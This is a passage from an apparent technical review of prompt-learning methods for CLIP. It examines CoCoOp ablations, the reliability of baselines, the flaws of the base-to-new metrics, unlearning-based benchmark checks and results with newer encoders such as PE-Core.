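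Without these penalties, this design averaged 84.21% on base classes and 71.79% on new classes. Adding them raised new-class accuracy to 75.38% and left base-class accuracy unchanged. Averaging the prompts from different training passes and using 60 hand-written templates as the reference then brought the scores to 84.26% and 76.10%. Khattak and colleagues also compared three ways of measuring the difference between the vectors. New-class accuracy varied by less than half a point, so the form of the penalty evidently matters much less than having one.

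PromptSRC's new-class accuracy is 1.9 points above that of zero-shot CLIP, so a static prompt need not lose accuracy on new classes. Even without its penalties, PromptSRC matched CoCoOp's original score. These results don't show that CoCoOp works by staying close to the hand-written prompt. Yao and colleagues compared distances only for CoOp, so their comparison doesn't show whether CoCoOp's class vectors move less.

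### Taking the image out of CoCoOp

The most direct test of CoCoOp's rationale is to keep the Meta-Net but remove its image input. Zhang and colleagues replaced the image vector with a single vector of random numbers, used for every image in training and testing. Averaged over the 11 datasets, this version was more accurate than CoCoOp on both base and new classes.

The altered prompt, which Zhang and colleagues describe as conditioned on noise, is as static as CoOp's because the noise never changes. If this version does better than CoOp, the reason must be how it is trained. For example, updating all the context vectors through a shared network could lead the optimizer to a different solution. The result counts strongly against the idea that CoCoOp's advantage depends on adapting to each image.

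They also tried inputs with real information about a group of images. Giving the Meta-Net the average image vector across all base classes or all new classes clearly beat CoCoOp, and a separate average for each class did better still. Neither works in practice, because both require images of the new classes in advance. Vectors computed from the class names alone did nearly as well as the class averages. These results run against the argument that a prompt generalizes better when it shifts attention from classes to individual images.

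The ablation needs to be repeated independently, because it comes from a single group that was proposing its own method, which conditions prompts on class names. It also tests only CoCoOp's way of using the image. In *CoPL*, Goswami, Karanam and colleagues (2023) argue that the problem is CoCoOp's reliance on a single vector for the whole image, and they condition the prompt on vectors for small patches instead. They report an average of 75.6% on new classes, but their scores for the individual datasets average only 70.1%, which is below CoCoOp's average. The shortfall is due to a very low score on EuroSAT. Their method is slightly ahead on the other ten datasets, which is weak evidence that there is a better way to use the image than CoCoOp's.

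### Whether the two goals conflict

Recent work on the cause focuses on the conflict between fitting the base classes and staying close to CLIP. In *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026) studied prompts trained with both a classification loss and a closeness penalty. At the end of training, the gradients of the two terms pointed in opposing directions on all four datasets tested, with both starting methods, CoOp and KgCoOp.

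Some opposition is expected at that point, because training that minimizes a weighted sum of two losses settles where their weighted gradients cancel, so they point in opposite directions unless both are zero. The training here included a third term, which makes the cancellation inexact, but the measurement is still weak evidence that the goals conflict from the start. In ordinary CoOp, which has no closeness penalty, Zhu and colleagues instead found that the angle between the classification gradient and the gradient towards CLIP's predictions settled near 90 degrees on StanfordCars and Caltech101, meaning that the two were largely unrelated.

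As a remedy, Marouf and colleagues train two prompts, one mainly for classification and one mainly for closeness, and blend their text vectors at test time. Compared with a similar method that trains one prompt, this raised the average harmonic mean by 0.78 points when training started from CoOp and by 0.33 when it started from KgCoOp. Seven alternative losses for a single prompt did not clearly improve on adjusting the penalty's weight. The gains suggest that sharing one prompt between the two goals slightly reduces performance. Both prompts are static, so the experiments do not test whether conditioning on the image helps. Neither this work nor the noise ablation establishes why CoCoOp did better than CoOp in the original test.

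## How the tests spread and what they measure

Researchers still use CoCoOp's tests four years later, although newer methods have long outperformed CoCoOp on them. By September 2025, the publication database Scopus had counted 1,306 citations of the CoCoOp paper by Zhou and colleagues. Papers presenting new methods in 2026 still report the base-to-new test, and often the cross-dataset test, among their main results. This is better evidence of adoption than the citation count, because a citation can be a passing mention.

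### Copied and rerun baselines

Some of these papers reprint the 2022 results instead of rerunning CoOp and CoCoOp. *MMLoP* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) and *ProCAP* (Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar, 2026) give the original averages for CLIP, CoOp and CoCoOp to the second decimal. Abbas and colleagues state that they took their baselines from the original publications.

Copying published results saves computation and protects older methods from careless reruns by researchers promoting a new one. It also preserves anything unusual about the original run. CoOp's copied accuracy on new classes is 63.22%, while three later runs with the same encoder and number of shots gave 68% to 70%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the highest, 70.01%, in *PPOM*. They needed their own runs because PPOM is an add-on for trained models. It averages a model's scores over nine views of each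 test image, eight of them slightly shifted.

The reruns change the size of the gaps between methods. The table compares the published harmonic means with those from the reruns. MMRL is a 2025 method that learns vectors for both of CLIP's encoders.

| Method | Published | Rerun by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| CoOp | 71.66 | 75.07 |
| KgCoOp | 77.00 | 76.02 |
| PromptSRC | 79.97 | 77.27 |
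| MMRL | 81.2 | 80.10 |

PromptSRC leads CoOp by 8.3 points in the published results but by only 2.2 in the rerun. The rerun may not be the fairer comparison, because PromptSRC's base accuracy in it is three points below the published figure. Wang and colleagues may have trained it poorly, and they don't give the training schedule. The four methods rank in the same order in both sets of results.

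Mixing copied and new results can also make a method look more effective than it is. PPOM raised CoOp's harmonic mean from 75.07 to 75.65, a gain of 0.58 points. The gain would look like 4.0 points if 75.65 were compared with the copied CoOp score of 71.66.

Even the copied figures don't always agree. Ghiasvand and colleagues report 79.70 for their own method, MMLoP, and 79.62 for PromptSRC. Abbas and colleagues list PromptSRC at its published value of 79.97, which would put it ahead of MMLoP.

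The 2022 averages were also published without the spread between runs. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind CoCoOp, ran it five times with 16 context vectors in *DECOOP*. CoCoOp's harmonic mean on FGVCAircraft averaged 27.87, with a standard deviation of 11.36. With that much variation, an average of three runs has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so the original score on this dataset, CoCoOp's worst, may be far from typical. On ImageNet the standard deviation was only 0.33.

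### Scores since 2022

The best published average harmonic mean has risen from CoCoOp's 75.8 to 82.7 with *DeAR* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). DeAR scores 85.9% on base classes and 79.7% on new ones. Its score on new classes is 5.5 points above zero-shot CLIP's, whereas CoCoOp's was 2.5 points below.

DeAR tries to add knowledge about the task without disturbing what CLIP already knows. Each layer of CLIP's image encoder has several attention heads, which work in parallel and pass information between parts of the image. The researchers matched each late head with phrases describing what it responds to, and sorted the phrases by topic. They then computed the entropy

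$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log_2 P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the share of a head's phrases on topic $j$. It is zero when every phrase concerns one topic and grows as the phrases spread out. DeAR adds learned vectors for colour, shape, texture, object and location. In high-entropy heads, which the researchers expect to carry CLIP's general knowledge, a mask stops these vectors from exchanging information with the original image vectors. The vectors that DeAR learns for the text encoder start out the same for every image, so the method doesn't rely on CoCoOp's remedy.

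Later results on the same encoder have not passed DeAR without extra data. ProCAP, from September 2026, reaches 81.3. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, November 2026) still lists DeAR as the best method without extra data. It also lists PromptKD combined with ATPrompt at 84.4, but that combination uses unlabelled images, text from a language model, or both.

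A better base-to-new score does not reliably bring better transfer to other datasets. PromptSRC beats CoCoOp by 4.4 points on new classes, but in the cross-dataset test it averages 65.81% against CoCoOp's 65.74%. ProCAP improves on both tests, with a cross-dataset average of 70.02%. The two tests evidently measure different abilities.

### When nobody has sorted the images

The base-to-new test gives CLIP only the class names from the half that contains the correct class, so someone must have sorted the images into base and new classes beforehand. The harmonic mean depends on the same sorting because it combines the accuracies from the two halves. The 2022 experiment avoided this assumption by giving CLIP all the class names together.

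A small invented example shows what the harmonic mean can miss. Suppose that dog and cat are base classes and wolf and lynx are new ones, with one test photograph of each. Model A gives these similarities:

| Photograph | "dog" | "cat" | "wolf" | "lynx" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Cat | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Wolf | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Lynx | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

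Model B is identical except that its similarity between the dog photograph and "wolf" is 0.37. Both models classify the two base photographs correctly when choosing only between "dog" and "cat". They also classify both new photographs correctly, so each has a harmonic mean of 100%. With all four names available, model A still makes no mistakes, but model B misclassifies the dog as a wolf and its accuracy drops to 75%.

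In *OpenworldAUC*, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. They show that for any model, one can construct another with the same harmonic mean that confuses base and new classes more often. The proof does not show that such models are common among real prompt-learning methods.

The DeCoOp paper offers evidence on real methods. These are its averages over the 11 datasets with ViT-B/16, where mixed accuracy means accuracy with all the class names available:

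| Method | Harmonic mean | Mixed accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 70.84 | 63.92 |
| CoOp | 72.14 | 65.57 |
| SHIP | 72.26 | 64.51 |
| CoCoOp | 74.72 | 67.67 |
| DeCoOp | 76.13 | 69.69 |

SHIP, which trains a generator of artificial image features, is slightly ahead of CoOp on the harmonic mean but a point behind on mixed accuracy. The other methods keep the same order on both measures. The order can also change on single datasets. On FGVCAircraft, CoOp has a lower harmonic mean than CLIP (29.38 against 30.25) but a higher mixed accuracy (24.80% against 23.94%). The flaw therefore affects some comparisons, but it doesn't overturn the original ranking of CLIP, CoOp and CoCoOp.

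The DeCoOp paper also measured how well each model separates images of base classes from images of new ones. It scored every image by the highest probability the model gave to any base class, then computed the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen base image scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 50%. CLIP averaged 80.67% and CoCoOp 78.72%, with CoCoOp lower on nine of the 11 datasets. CoCoOp's training therefore slightly weakened this separation, which the harmonic mean doesn't measure.

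A simple combination of CLIP and CoOp dealt with much of the problem. Zero-shot CLIP first sorted the images by whether they looked more like a base class or a new one. CoOp then classified the images on the base side, and CLIP classified the rest. Mixed accuracy was 68.03%, compared with 65.57% for CoOp alone and 67.67% for CoCoOp, so a static prompt used together with CLIP did about as well as a prompt conditioned on the image. DeCoOp replaces CLIP in the sorting step with detectors trained by treating some of the base classes as new.

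Mixed accuracy also has a weakness, since it depends on the share of test images from each half of the classes. If a model correctly labels 80% of base images and 40% of new ones when choosing among all the class names, its mixed accuracy is 76% when nine-tenths of the images are base images and 44% when nine-tenths are new. AUROC avoids this dependence but doesn't measure whether the model finds the right class within a half.

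Hua and colleagues designed OpenworldAUC to cover both skills without depending on the mix of images. It takes a random base image $x_b$ and a random new image $x_n$, with correct labels $y_b$ and $y_n$, and asks for three successes at once:

$$\mathrm{OpenworldAUC} = P\big(g(x_b)=y_b,\; r(x_b)>r(x_n),\; h(x_n)=y_n\big)$$

Here $g$ classifies among base classes, $h$ among new classes, and $r$ is a score that should be higher for base images. In the example, $r$ is an image's highest base similarity minus its highest new similarity. For model A, $r$ is 0.04 for both base photographs and −0.06 and −0.04 for the new ones. All four pairs of a base and a new photograph succeed, and OpenworldAUC is 1. For model B, $r$ is −0.07 for the dog photograph, lower than for both new photographs, so two of the four pairs fail and OpenworldAUC is 0.5.

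OpenworldAUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a different mistake. If model A's similarities to "wolf" and "lynx" all rose by 0.06, it would mislabel both base photographs when choosing among four names. Every $r$ would also fall by 0.06, so their order, and OpenworldAUC, would stay the same. A high value means that $r$ ranks base images above new ones, but the user still has to find a suitable cut-off. Hua and colleagues introduced the measure together with a method trained to maximize it, so the method's lead on OpenworldAUC is weaker evidence in its favor than its results on other measures.

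### Classes that CLIP has probably seen

CLIP's training data very likely include captioned pictures of the same kinds of pets, cars and aircraft that serve as new classes for the learned prompt. Outsiders can't check because the data are not public. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) asked how well few-shot methods would do if CLIP had not already seen the classes.

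Retraining CLIP without the classes was impossible, so they used unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove particular knowledge. For each weight $\theta$ in CLIP, they estimated its importance for the dataset to forget, $F_f$, and for other datasets to retain, $F_r$. If $F_f$ exceeded $\alpha F_r$, they shrank the weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_r}{F_f},\,1\right)\theta$$

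The constant $\alpha$ controls how many weights change, and $\lambda$ controls how much they shrink. Kravets and colleagues used this method to make the model forget each of seven datasets separately. Zero-shot accuracy on the forgotten dataset became very low, while accuracy on five held-out datasets fell by at most about 3%. They then trained 13 existing methods on 1 to 16 images per class from the forgotten dataset and tested them on the same classes.

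Averaged over datasets and numbers of shots, CoOp's accuracy fell from 71.4% with the original CLIP to 15.3% after unlearning, while CoCoOp's average after unlearning was 6.8%. Even with 16 images per class, CoOp reached only 22.0% and CoCoOp 11.2%. In ordinary few-shot tests, these methods therefore seem to get most of their accuracy from knowledge already in CLIP, which a few context vectors cannot replace.

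KgCoOp also averaged 6.8%, perhaps because its penalty keeps the prompt close to text vectors that unlearning has damaged. But closeness to CLIP can't be the whole explanation, because PromptSRC also has closeness penalties and averaged 20.1%, while the same design without them averaged 15.8%.

One possible objection is that unlearning might damage CLIP's general ability to learn instead of just removing the classes. To check, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet. Some never saw the dog, bird or vehicle classes, while another saw all of ImageNet and then unlearned one of these groups. If unlearning works, few-shot training should give similar results in both cases. These are average accuracies on the missing group, in per cent:

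| Method and treatment | Dogs | Birds | Vehicles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoOp, never seen | 2.6 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| CoOp, unlearned | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| CoCoOp, never seen | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| CoCoOp, unlearned | 4.2 | 6.1 | 4.7 |

Both methods scored low whether the model had unlearned birds or never seen them, and slightly higher after unlearning, so damage from unlearning probably doesn't explain their low scores here. But unlearning may leave usable traces. SEPRES, the method that Kravets and colleagues propose, reached 34.7% on birds after unlearning and only 17.5% when the model had never seen them. The small models also limit the check. A CLIP trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs without birds would have learned far more about other animals than a model trained on ImageNet alone.

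This experiment trains and tests each method on the same classes, so it isn't a base-to-new test and can't show whether CoOp harms performance on classes outside its training set. CLIP's earlier exposure to new classes doesn't account for that harm, since CLIP and CoOp share the same pretrained encoders, but it does change what a good score on those classes means. No method in the base-to-new test receives training images of the new classes, so the test mainly measures how much of CLIP's existing knowledge of them remains after prompt training. It gives little evidence of how a method would handle something unfamiliar to CLIP, such as a newly discovered disease.

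### New classes with a stronger encoder

If accuracy on new classes comes mostly from pretraining, a better pretrained model should raise it without any prompt learning. Bensaid and colleagues tested this with PE-Core, a family of newer image-text models. Their starting point is a formula for combining a class's name with its labelled images:

$$\hat m_c = \frac{n\,\bar x_c + \kappa\, t_c}{n+\kappa}$$

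The estimated centre of class $c$, $\hat m_c$, is a weighted average of its text vector $t_c$ and the mean $\bar x_c$ of its $n$ image vectors. The text vector counts as much as $\kappa$ images. The best measured $\kappa$ was 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core. A new class has no images ($n = 0$), so its estimated centre is its text vector, as in ordinary zero-shot classification.

Their method, TASP, follows the same idea. For base classes, it fits a logistic regression to the frozen image vectors and counts each class name as an extra training example. For new classes, it uses the encoder's zero-shot classifier unchanged. Bensaid and colleagues also ran three prompt-learning methods on the ViT-B/16 version of PE-Core, with the same base-to-new splits:

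| Encoder and method | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PE-Core-L, TASP | 92.7 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| PE-Core ViT-B/16, TASP | 89.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| PE-Core ViT-B/16, CoOp | 89.2 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| PE-Core ViT-B/16, KgCoOp | 88.6 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| PE-Core ViT-B/16, PromptSRC | 90.2 | 86.3 | 88.2 |

The score of 90.8 is 8.1 points above DeAR's, but most of that lead comes from the encoder. PE-Core-L's image encoder has 317 million parameters, compared with 86 million for CLIP's ViT-B/16, and takes larger images. Even at the smaller size, PE-Core with TASP beats DeAR by 5.1 points without learning anything about the new classes. Bensaid and colleagues conclude that "base-to-novel measures the zero-shot quality of the text head", the part of the model that turns class names into classifiers.

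That conclusion is a little too strong, because the harmonic mean can also rise from gains on base classes alone. In another run, TASP kept CLIP's text vectors but added image features from DINOv3, which has no text encoder. New-class accuracy was 74.3%, about the same as zero-shot CLIP, but base accuracy reached 88.8%. The harmonic mean of 80.9 is higher than PromptSRC's published 80.0, although PromptSRC is 1.8 points better on new classes.

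On PE-Core ViT-B/16, too, prompt training still affects accuracy on new classes. CoOp scored 4.5 points below the zero-shot classifier, so its failure isn't limited to the 2021 CLIP. The loss was smaller on SigLIP, another image-text model, where CoOp scored 79.7% against 80.7% zero-shot. KgCoOp beat PE-Core's zero-shot classifier by 1.0 point, so a learned prompt can still outperform a hand-written one on a strong encoder, even for classes absent from training.

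PromptSRC's result is less certain because its training often collapsed to chance on PE-Core. Only one random seed produced valid runs for its full average, while the CoOp and KgCoOp averages each use three. Bensaid and colleagues did not run CoCoOp, so their experiments don't show whether conditioning on the image would help with the newer encoder. TASP also benefits from the pre-sorted images that Hua and colleagues object to. It uses one classifier for base classes and another for new ones, and the sorting determines which one handles each image.
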